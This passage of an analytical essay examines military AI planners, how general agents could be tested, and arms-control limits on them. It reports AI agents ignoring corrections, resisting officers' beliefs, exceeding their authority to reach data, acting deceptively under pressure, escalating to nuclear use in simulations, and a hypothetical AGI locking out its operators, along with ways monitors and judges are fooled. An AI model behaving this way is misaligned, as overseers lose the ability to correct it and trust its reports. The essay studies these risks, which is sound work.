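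According to Sun, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the humans about 17 seconds per scenario. One person couldn't analyze a battle in that time, so the comparison must assume either a large team or a very shallow assessment. With a team of 100, each planner would have about 29 minutes per scenario. The comparison also covers only how quickly the system processes scenarios, not whether its plans are good.

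### False reports and the central planner

The purges may make a central planner less reliable as well as more attractive. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. The Central Military Commission evidently knows about the problem, since in late 2025 it issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim argues that the resulting false data would distort any AI that relies on human reports. Software that works from sensor data, such as sonar recordings, is much less exposed because that data doesn't depend on officers' honesty.

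Suppose a planner must choose one of three brigades to defend a port. Two commanders truthfully report that 70 percent of their trucks work. The third reports 95 percent, although the real figure is 50, so the planner sends the third brigade. Better reasoning from the same three reports would not prevent the mistake. A broad system might catch the lie if it could also see fuel deliveries and repair records, since a brigade with so many working trucks should be using more fuel. This is an advantage over separate tools, but only until officers learn to falsify the fuel records too.

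The *PLA Daily* discusses bad training data often and competently. Lim found about 340 articles on AI and data quality, including warnings that skewed data might lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets. None of them connected the purges to false reporting, and false reporting to the data that military AI needs. Officers may well understand the connection but be unable to discuss it openly, which would make the problem harder to fix.

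Fear of punishment makes Chinese leaders want an AI planner more, but it also makes the reports the planner would use less reliable. It does little harm to narrow targeting software. If leaders notice that the planner's plans are bad, they may come to trust sensors and narrow weapons more than AI advice, but otherwise demand for the planner could keep growing however badly it performs.

### How each side reads the other

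China and the United States can each see some of what the other's military wants but very little of what it uses. Many PLA requests are for ways to counter American strengths, such as submarines and satellites. American officials have presented their drone plans as a response to China's, and the 2026 US targeting doctrine cites rivals' progress in AI as a reason the US might need fully autonomous systems. Analysts in Shanghai follow the Pentagon's purchases of commercial AI models.

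Progress in the underlying models adds to the worry. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, no longer considers it safe to assume that these models are six months behind the American frontier in cyber capabilities. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers used output from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own. Each government can take this as a reason to hurry, although a model that is good at finding software flaws isn't necessarily good at planning a military campaign.

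Requests and announcements are easy to mistake for working systems. An American reader may see a small PLA order for a prototype as a new Chinese capability, and a Chinese reader can make the same mistake with a Pentagon press release. Probasco and colleagues warn that the PLA's wish for AI that interprets world events from open sources could complicate deterrence, since the US would be sending signals to software as well as people. Such a system could also make this mistake. If it collected the Agent Network announcement, it might report that American commanders already receive targeting options within seconds.

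These misreadings probably increase demand for general agents more than demand for drones. China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft at its September 2025 parade, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Foreign analysts could photograph and count them, even if they couldn't tell how autonomous each one was. They can't count AI planners inside a headquarters this way. The written evidence is also disappearing, since the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. A government that fears its rival already has such a planner will struggle to find evidence that the rival doesn't.

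## Tests of whether general agents are predictable enough for command

A government can only guess how good its rival's AI planner is, but it can test its own. The strongest argument for narrow systems is that test results help predict the next mission only if it resembles the test, which is more likely when a system has a narrow set of tasks.

### How many clean trials an army would need

If a weapon fails once in every 1,000 uses, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3/*n*, so 300 trials give a limit of 1 in 100. If one trial fails, testers need about 4,700 in total to reach the 1-in-1,000 limit.

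Engineers can test a drone's terminal guidance 3,000 times by running the software on recorded flights. The results apply only to conditions like those in the recordings, so 3,000 summer flights reveal little about how the software performs in snow. But the engineers know the drone may encounter snow, and they can record flights in it.

Each trial of the port planner is a whole planning problem, and someone has to judge the resulting plan. If a single planning team took a week for each analysis, the low end of the estimate for MA-Bench, it would need nearly 58 years to write 3,000 of them for comparison. An officer who spent only an hour judging each of the agent's 3,000 plans would need about a year and a half.

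Running ten crises 300 times each would produce 3,000 plans but far fewer independent trials. An agent that handles one island port well will probably do so again, but repeating that success shows nothing about how it would handle a river port. Statisticians adjust by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per crisis and *ρ* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With 300 runs per crisis and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 97 trials. As a rough guide, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to 3 percent.

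Memory makes the problem worse, because an agent that remembers earlier runs may behave differently on the next one. Testers can wipe its memory between runs, but an army that wants the agent to follow a campaign for weeks won't wipe it in service. The tests would therefore not show how the agent behaves in a headquarters with weeks of accumulated memory.

### Errors over a long task

Small error rates also compound over the steps of a planner's task, as they do in the Air Force's chained services. If each of 20 steps works 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. This again assumes that steps fail independently, that one bad step ruins the result and that nobody corrects it.

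Checks and retries can change the result a lot. Suppose a program checks each step and sends any step it rejects back for one unchecked retry. The program never rejects good work.

| Each of the 20 steps | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% reliable, no checks | 82% |
| 95% reliable, no checks | 36% |
| 95% reliable, check catches 80% of errors, retry works 95% of the time | 79% |
| The same, but retry works 50% of the time | 54% |
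| 95% reliable, check catches 20% of errors, retry works 95% of the time | 44% |

In the third row, the check misses a fifth of the errors, which leaves 1 percent of steps wrong, and retries fail on another 0.2 percent. Retries may fail more often, as in the fourth row, if the agent misreads the same report again. The last row could describe a checker that shares the agent's blind spots, as a second copy of the same model might. Retrying is also possible only while the step is reversible, which is true of drafting a fuel estimate but not of an order that ships have already followed.

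Assuming that steps fail independently can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Suppose every task has 20 steps. Half of the tasks are so easy that no step fails, and in the other half each step works 90 percent of the time. The average step is still 95 percent reliable, but 56 percent of tasks succeed, compared with the 36 percent expected if failures were independent. All of the failures are on the hard tasks, though, and a commander probably wants the most help with those.

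METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. It calls this length the model's time horizon and reports it for 50 and 80 percent success. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a mistake that makes the task fail, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one, and a 99 percent horizon would be about a seventieth. A model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would then complete tasks of nearly four hours 80 percent of the time, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. The real gaps between horizons will differ because the risk isn't constant. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, which is easier to check than a campaign plan.

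### Which test methods work for agents

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) wrote the most detailed study of how armed forces could test such agents, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions behind established tests. The port planner could violate each of these assumptions.

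| What testers assume | How the port planner could break it |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behavior into classes and test a sample of each | It invents a kind of plan that no test included |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which reports and databases to read |
| It connects to a fixed set of systems | Someone links it to the harbor authority's schedule after the tests |
| Repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | A different guess early on leads to a different plan |
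| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory fills with weeks of its own conclusions |
| Its objective stays fixed | It begins to put unloading speed ahead of protecting the ships |
| Parts that pass alone will work together | The fuel agent and the strike agent assume different timetables |
| An operator can understand it and step in | It revises plans faster than the officer can read them |

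Sorting behavior into classes lets testers check only a small sample, but this can fail badly with an agent. In one hypothetical case, an agent proposes two reassignments. One would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would move the unit protecting the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both belong to the class "reassign a unit", so a tester might examine only the harmless one and approve both.

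Testers can already use some methods to support limited claims about an agent. They can repeat a task from the same starting state and measure how much the results vary. They can log every use of a tool, though the log won't show which memory caused a decision. They can also replay a recorded run to reproduce a fault. Ordinary software can block forbidden actions, such as sending a message to a gun battery without an officer's approval code. This requires a precise rule, and "don't disrupt the port's civilian trade more than necessary" is too vague for a program to enforce.

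Other methods exist, but nobody has shown that they work for military agents. Language models can grade long records of an agent's actions, but in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Altering an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, also raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might exploit this. Makers of self-driving cars define the roads, weather and speeds for which they have tested a car. An army could define a planner's mission in a similar way, but an enemy, unlike the weather, can study the planner and look for conditions outside its tests.

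Testers also need to examine teams of agents as a whole. In one experiment, an attacker could get unsafe output from either of two models alone less than 3 percent of the time, but succeeded 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment did not test a military system, but Agent Network and Thunderforge also combine agents. Testing a whole team is difficult because in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

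Some problems have no accepted test. If the port planner moves guns from the western channel to the eastern one, the change may reflect new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent. The order looks the same either way, and Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for telling the two cases apart. Nobody has settled how large a change in behavior should trigger new tests or withdrawal, either. Richard and colleagues consider supervision the largest gap, but they did not assess methods for it because those require experiments on people.

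They inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods rather than by testing an agent, and classified programs may have solved some of them. Many of the newer methods they discuss come from preprints, so even their optimistic findings are provisional.

They still think testers can support narrow claims about a general agent. A force could test the planner for one job, such as drafting supply plans from five named databases, with software that prevents it from sending orders. The force would measure how much the plans varied, inspect the steps behind them, set an expiry date for the evidence, and keep monitoring once the planner was in use. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network, which could probably support only narrow claims like these. Such claims favor narrow uses but don't require a narrow model, so a force could buy a general model and still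 field something much like a service.

### Six ways to lose control of an agent

An agent can also perform its task well and still be hard to command. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, names six control failures that come from the abilities that make agents useful. In the port example they might look like this:

- **Interpretive divergence:** The commander says to "keep the channel open", and the agent takes this to include attacking boats that only might lay mines.
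- **Correction absorption:** Told to stop favoring the western channel, the agent acknowledges the order and produces nearly the same plan.
- **Belief resistance:** The agent has collected so many reports of mines that it gives little weight to an officer who says they are fishing floats.
- **Commitment irreversibility:** It books barges, moves fuel and reassigns guns. Each step is minor and authorized, but together they commit the force to one plan.
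- **State divergence:** After a week, the officer's idea of what the agent is doing no longer matches what it is doing, so corrections make little sense to it.
- **Cascade severance:** One agent behaves oddly after reading false data. The others treat it as a threat and become harder to correct themselves, until the commander loses control of the group.

A drone that follows waypoints can't do most of these things, since it has no interpretation of its orders to defend.

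Sahoo proposes a framework that measures each failure continuously on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full control. The overall control score is the lowest of the six measures, so good results on five don't offset a bad one. As the score falls, software outside the agent places tighter limits on what it may do. Below 0.6, for example, the agent may take only reversible actions. Commanders would also set a limit called an "irreversibility budget". Each action would count toward the limit according to how hard it is to undo, and the agent would have to stop for permission once it reached the limit. Small, harmless corrections, disguised as routine orders, would test whether the agent still obeys.

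The paper reports no test of the framework on a real system. It demonstrates the scores in an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one makes only 40 percent of the change, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets some of that drone's beliefs, and the score rises to 0.86 by minute 45.

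The invented mission also shows a problem with the thresholds. The framework divides the drone's 40 percent compliance by the required 60 percent, which gives 0.67, but its alert for that measure triggers only below 0.6. The drones lost their autonomy because the score for a different measure, the gap between their beliefs and the commander's, had fallen to 0.58. Without that low score, the framework would have called for closer monitoring but let a drone that had ignored most of an order continue. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration with real data, and that an enemy could deliberately lower the scores to make the agents stop working.

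### Nuclear crises in simulation

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in command by having them run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern, though the models tested are now out of date.

A more recent simulation, from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each turn went as follows:

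1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war.
4. The game revealed both actions at once and adjusted the balance of territory. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more extreme by accident.

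In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons against military targets. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
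| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate how often weapons were fired, because a threat of strategic attack ranks above tactical use on the game's scale, so a model that only made the threat would still count. The last column includes accidental escalation as well as deliberate choices. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

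GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline and won 75 percent of them. Without one, it rarely reached that level and lost every game against another model. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. But the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' choices may therefore reflect the rules more than how they would advise a government. No people played the same game, so the results don't show that human leaders would have held back.

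*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a later and much larger test, related to the game but with no opponent and no territory to win. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the problem, then gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 multiple-choice answers.

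The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers to the escalation questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but also chose no escalation most often, at 58 percent. The nuclear rates are much lower than in the simulated crises. The comparison is loose because one test uses single questions and the other counts the worst moment in a long game. Also, only GPT-5.2 was tested in both. Still, the difference suggests that a model's aggression depends heavily on the situation.

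The models were inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts and in at least four runs to 67 percent. Some disagreement was likely because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows answers to vary. A headquarters could choose a steadier setting, but models can still vary under settings that users expect to make their answers repeatable. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. The benchmark can't show whether that reflects sensible strategy or a stereotype.

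### From simulated leaders to a planning agent

A planning agent under a commander has much less power than these simulated leaders. If the port planner proposes something reckless, the commander can refuse it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

But the same habits could affect which options reach the commander. An agent that never concedes might offer three plans for fighting over the eastern channel and none for giving it up. The commander could fix this by requiring one plan that involves withdrawal or negotiation, because a model that doesn't choose concessions may still be able to propose them. Inconsistency is harder to fix by instruction. Staff at two headquarters might ask the agent the same question and get different recommendations, without knowing that a second run could have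 changed the answer.

The deadline effect matters most for testing. A planner that seems cautious in an exercise with no deadline may choose much riskier actions when it is told that a port will fall by morning. Testers should therefore give it the same problem with and without a deadline, since commanders will often use it under pressure.

### Agents that exceed their authority

Evidence from outside war games also suggests that current agents don't always stay within their orders. Richard and colleagues cite research in which many leading models broke the rules of their task, or acted deceptively over several steps, when testers pressured them. For an army, this can be worse than a bad plan. If an agent got into a harbor database without permission and then produced an excellent plan, it would get full marks on a test that scored only the plan.

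Newer models weren't reliably safer than older ones, which is evidence against expecting more capable models to be automatically more obedient. A developer's tests can also go wrong. Richard and colleagues point to failures in evaluation programs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic's disclosure covered three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests. An army that tests agents on live networks would risk incidents of its own, while tests on an isolated copy would leave out some of the systems the agent might meet in service.

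An army could limit the agent's access to what its task needs. That works well for a planner that reads a fixed set of files, but less well for one that has to look for information nobody thought to provide. The ability to find such information is one of the main reasons to want a general agent.

### Are human staffs any better?

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that human staffs also miss reports, misread orders and exceed their authority. No human staff could pass 3,000 independent planning trials, yet armies trust them. If an agent makes fewer serious mistakes than the officers it would replace, rejecting it for being imperfect would lead to more deaths.

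General agents have to be compared with real staffs, but there is little evidence on how staffs would do on the same tests. Neither MA-Bench nor the simulated nuclear crises included human participants. The Air Force's tools beat people at building courses of action, but the problems were bounded and the tools had preparation that the people didn't have. In one earlier study of a broader problem, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Those models are also old, so the result doesn't establish how today's would compare.

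A fair trial would give the same documents and deadline to staffs working alone, staffs with an agent, and the agent alone. Judges who didn't know who had written each plan would count serious errors and omissions. A separate log would record any use of data or tools without permission. Testers would need about 60 plans from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of plans with serious errors from 50 percent to 25 percent, and about 1,500 to detect a fall from 5 percent to 3 percent. Such a trial could show that agents are generally better or worse than staffs, but it probably couldn't show which is more likely to cause a rare disaster.

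Equal error rates wouldn't make the agent and the staff equally safe, either. An officer who doubts an order can ask about it, and a commander who has worked with that officer for a year knows which mistakes to expect. Different staffs also tend to make different mistakes. If ten headquarters use copies of the same agent, all ten may misread the same report, and an enemy who learns what fools one copy can use it against the rest. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers for this reason, though the army would then have to test each supplier's agent.

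## What a limit on general agents would cost armed forces

No test so far shows that a general agent is safe to command, but an army might accept an unreliable agent if it were useful enough. What an army would lose under a limit depends on what the agent could do that permitted services could not. Suppose states banned agents that do many kinds of task, set some of their own goals, run for long stretches and act on the world. An army could still have software that drafts three plans for the port and then stops. But it would lose the planner that watches the port for a month and the cyber agent that picks its next target inside an enemy's network. People disagree about how much those losses would matter in a war.

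### Planning services under human command

Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a commander can use its abilities without giving it command. The software would discard an option only if another was better on every count. It would drop a port plan that took longer and lost more lives than another, but it would send the commander both a slow, safe plan and a fast, risky one.

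The way developers score the planner affects how accurately it presents options to commanders. If they score it by how often commanders take its advice, it will learn to persuade them. Drexler would instead score each option by what would happen if the commander chose it, which removes the reward for persuasion. He concedes that competition may still favor systems whose advice is misleadingly attractive. The Pentagon could unintentionally encourage such systems because it bases funding for its AI projects partly on measures of use.

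People can make decisions in advance, so human choice need not be slow either. American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. The port's commander could decide on Monday that the guns will move west if the eastern channel closes, and if it closes on Thursday, software could issue the order within seconds. When no earlier decision fits, Drexler thinks a hurried leader could scan a menu of good options and make a gut choice. He expects few surprises to need a faster strategic response than that. He argues that the risks grow and the benefits shrink as software takes over higher-level decisions, so competition gives leaders little reason to hand those decisions over.

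Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority, but that would protect only the top of the hierarchy. A leader who distrusts the generals, as Xi Jinping seems to, could keep final authority and still hand most of the generals' work to an agent.

### When joined services become an agent

Drexler acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In a military headquarters, this could happen through ordinary upgrades. The Air Force's orchestrator passes data between programs that each make one decision. Engineers might next let it choose which program to run, then let it reject a weak result and run the program again. Later they might let it write new tasks when the situation changes. It would then be doing the port planner's job, although every program under it still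 performed a single task.

An army could slow this drift with three restrictions:

- **Task limits.** Each service gets a specific job and a list of permitted data and tools. "Estimate the fuel for these three plans" is such a job, and "keep the port open" is not. The joining software may pass results along but may not write new tasks.
- **Expiry.** A planning run might stop after six hours and erase its working memory.
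- **Human approval between stages.** An officer reads the intelligence summary before the planning software receives it, and approves a plan before other software turns it into orders.

A time limit on each run is easy to evade. A timer could start a new planner every six hours that reads the previous plan and continues it. Each run would expire on schedule, but the system as a whole would have a lasting goal and a memory. To prevent this, a person would have to start each run and restate its purpose. Approval between stages can also become a formality, so inspectors would need records of what the approving officer saw and how long they spent on it.

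The army would lose some useful abilities under the restrictions. After its memory is erased, a planning agent has no record of why the staff rejected a route on Tuesday unless somebody wrote the reason down. A more serious objection is that the approvals take time.

### The argument from speed

Some critics of the services model think a single system with access to all the information would outperform a collection of services. It could recognize that a cyberattack on the harbor's cranes and a group of boats near the eastern channel were part of the same operation, and respond to both at once. They think its advantages would be faster decisions and actions coordinated across fronts and over time, and that it would not need to be far more intelligent than the services or able to modify itself.

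The objection is harder to answer if the agent does not modify itself. Much of Drexler's case is against agents that rewrite themselves. Armies have their own reason to reject such agents, because the system in service would no longer be the one they tested. A stable agent with a wide view avoids that problem, though it is still hard to test.

As a hypothetical example of when the delay would matter, suppose planning has seven stages and software needs one minute for each, so a single agent finishes in seven minutes. If an officer takes ten minutes to approve the work at each of the six handovers, planning takes 67 minutes. That is fast enough for orders due in six hours, but if the enemy changes its approach every half hour, each plan is out of date before it is finished. With approvals at only two handovers, planning takes 27 minutes, which is just fast enough.

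An army could therefore keep the approvals before irreversible steps, such as moving guns, and drop the check on the fuel estimate. The orchestrator would then do more work without supervision, so the army would gain speed but lose some of the protection.

Faster planning also shortens a response less than it seems to when people and equipment have to move. If the guns need five hours to reach the western channel, saving an hour of planning cuts the total response from about six hours to five. Nothing has to travel by road inside a computer network, so an agent's speed matters much more there. A limit on general agents would probably hinder armed forces most in cyber operations.

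Services could get much of the wider view by reading from a shared record. They could then connect the cranes with the boats, but approvals would still cause delay. Separate services with their own sources might also protect the army from deception, since one false report could mislead a single agent's whole response.

### Full automation as a deterrent

A state might want a general agent even if it hoped never to use it. A rival that automated slightly more of its command system might be able to act before the state could respond. Each state would therefore want to be able to automate at least as much as the other, which would eventually lead both to prepare to automate everything. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a similar problem with far more powerful AI, in which a state facing strong competition may have to deploy superintelligence or lose.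 A state that expects to fall behind might also consider preventive action, including war.

An agent held in reserve would be a poor deterrent in some ways. It would deter a rival only if the rival knew about it, and revealing it would encourage the rival to build one too. It would also have little experience with the forces it was meant to direct, and its owner would switch it on in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

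A verified agreement might make the reserve less necessary. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that defected from a verified agreement on AI development would find it harder to build a large lead, so it would probably gain less from moving first, even though the possibility of sudden defection may at first make the agreement appear less stable. The same could hold for military agents. If both states had good services and either could turn them into an agent within weeks, neither would gain much by starting first.

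Drexler answers that AI services could provide the defense. He argues that an agent can dominate only if everyone else lacks comparable abilities, so a well-prepared world could oppose it with services that have far more computing power, sensors and weapons. Developers would prepare these services through simulated contests that favored the attacker. However, Drexler sets aside most of the question of how states would build such a defense. He notes that many nominally defensive systems can also attack, which frightens neighbors into arming. His sketch also relies on defenders being able to prepare unopposed, although a rival army would have good reason to oppose them.

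### Zweibelson's warning

Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army infantry officer, thinks officers should take a leading part in this debate. He directed US Space Command's Strategic Innovation Group when he published *The Singleton Paradox* (2023). In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), he argues that the military profession must advise policymakers, companies and academics on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain, which would make it far more capable than the port planner.

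Zweibelson's main reason is that a nuclear weapon does only what people designed it to do, whereas AGI could change its own purpose and act against its owners. Strategies that treat AGI as just another powerful weapon would not account for this danger. He also fears that a state might launch a nuclear first strike on a rival that was about to reach AGI, because the rival would be vulnerable only until then.

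He is much less confident than Drexler that people can keep command and still compete. He asks how states that refuse to let AGI control their instruments of power could match states that allow it, even with AGI advising their leaders. But he doesn't conclude that handing over control would be safe. In one of his scenarios, leaders of 27 countries promise that people will control a new defense network, and a week later the operators are locked out.

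Zweibelson doubts that authoritarian or hostile regimes would accept real restrictions, and he wants democracies to keep a lead through export controls and tighter security. He also warns that fear of a Chinese victory could make democracies reckless. The two concerns conflict, because keeping a lead may require the haste he considers dangerous.

His scenarios are not evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030 or seize control of weapons. The case for officers to study the problem is stronger than the case for his timetable, since armed forces routinely prepare for unlikely disasters. The scenarios give an army much less reason to adopt a general agent now, because in his account the winner of the race may also be destroyed.

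### An illustration with two states

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments fit together. In it, *v* is a general agent's military value beyond that of the best permitted services, and *c* is the harm its unpredictable behavior does to its owner. An agent that gives one state an advantage of *v* puts the other at an equal disadvantage. If both adopt agents, the advantages cancel out and each state still suffers *c*.

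| This state | Its rival | This state's payoff | If *v* = 3, *c* = 1 | If *v* = 0.5, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts | Abstains | *v* − *c* | 2 | −0.5 |
| Abstains | Adopts | −*v* | −3 | −0.5 |
| Adopts | Adopts | −*c* | −1 | −1 |

When *v* is 3, adopting raises a state's result from 0 to 2 if the rival abstains, and from −3 to −1 if the rival adopts. Both states therefore adopt and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither did. Both would benefit from a limit, but each would have a motive to break it.

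When *v* is 0.5, adopting makes a state worse off by 0.5 whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty to abstain. A rival's agent would still do some harm, but adopting one in response would add to it.

Better services make restraint easier because *v* measures only what the agent adds to them. If planning services improved until the agent's extra value fell from 3 to 0.5, states would lose their reason to adopt it, even if the agent had not changed. Greater reliability makes restraint harder. If engineers reduced *c* to 0.3, an agent with a *v* of 0.5 would be worth adopting again, though it would also do its owner less harm.

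Governments don't know either number. If two governments believe *v* is 3 when it is 0.5, both adopt and each loses 1 for nothing. Uncertainty can produce the same result even if neither government is mistaken. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that *v* is 5 and an 80 percent chance that it is 0.25. The average is 1.2, above a *c* of 1, so a government that goes by averages would adopt an agent that will probably be of little use.

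Military value is especially hard to estimate when AI speeds up research. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Detection could then improve enough to undermine the twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines before the last one deployed. A ministry that measured only the staff hours an agent saved would miss an effect this large. But the gain counts toward *v* only if it requires a general agent, and Drexler expects research services to be able to speed up science too.

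The cost, *c*, may be even harder to estimate. Suppose a very powerful agent is worth 100 to its owner but might destroy that owner, a loss of 2,000. If the chance of that is 10 percent, *c* is 200 and adoption is not worthwhile. If the chance is 1 percent, *c* is 20 and adoption looks attractive. Two governments that agree on everything else could make opposite choices because they estimate this probability differently, and nobody can measure it. An owner may also ignore harm to civilians or other countries, which makes its *c* lower than the full cost.

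**Unequal states** may disagree about whether to have a limit at all. Suppose an agent is worth 3 to one state and 1.5 to its rival, and *c* is 1 for both. If both adopt agents, the first state gets 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the second gets 1.5 − 1 − 3 = −2.5. A limit gives both 0, so the first state would rather race. The second could offer it a concession worth between 0.5 and 2.5, perhaps on other weapons, and both would be better off than if they raced. The state that gains more from agents need not be the richer one, since an army short of good officers might gain more from an AI planner than an army with plenty.

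**Secret adoption** threatens even a limit that both states want. When *v* is 3 and *c* is 1, a state gains 2 by cheating while its rival abstains. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 8 if the chance of being caught is 25 percent, or 4 if the chance is 50 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly distinguishes verification, which provides information about what other states are doing, from enforcement, which raises the penalty for defection.

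Countries may also have less time to catch a cheater. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower, where monitoring is costly and secret advances are possible. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a secret project can reach the paused frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In the paper's example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Verified joint safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

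These figures depend on the example's assumptions and concern a pause in AI development rather than a limit on military agents. A limit on agents might leave even less warning, because a cheater would already have powerful services and might only need to add memory and software that assigns tasks.

### Weapon limits and agent limits

Public debate about military AI often focuses on weapons that choose their own targets, but a limit on those weapons would cover very different systems from a limit on general agents. The comparison below assumes that the weapon limit uses the definitions and exclusions in US Directive 3000.09.

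| System | Limit on autonomous weapons | Limit on general agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Not covered, because the pilot selects the target | Not covered |
| Russia's V2U, if it selects its own targets | Covered | Not covered |
| Planning agent that works for weeks and sends targets to an officer for approval | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Agent that spreads through an enemy's network | Not covered, because cyberspace is excluded | Covered |
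| Language model that directs many armed drones | Covered if it selects targets | Covered if it plans its own steps and runs for long periods |

A state could obey the weapon limit by having an officer select the targets, and still let a staff agent decide which reports matter, which buildings look suspicious and which plans the commander sees. If the limit were extended to recommendations, it would also cover simple software that highlights a tank on a pilot's screen.

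A limit on general agents would not cover most drones, because they perform few kinds of task and their operators set the goal. Armed forces could keep buying guided drones by the hundred thousand, which would make the limit easier for them to accept. But it would not protect a civilian whose truck a V2U drone mistakes for a military one. States that also wanted to prevent such mistakes would need a separate limit on weapon autonomy.

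Other limits would apply to the development of AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restrictions that would block more capable general models but allow safe, narrow ones. It names countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by member states as threats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a future in which countries restrict the size of new training runs. Neither restriction would necessarily stop an army from building the port planner from a model it already had.

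Inspectors would find the training limit easier to check than the agent limit. *Against racing to AGI* notes that frontier development may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor, although more efficient algorithms could change this. The difference between a service and an agent may only be whether an officer or a timer starts the next run. To check that, inspectors would need records from inside a military headquarters, which few armed forces would willingly show a rival.
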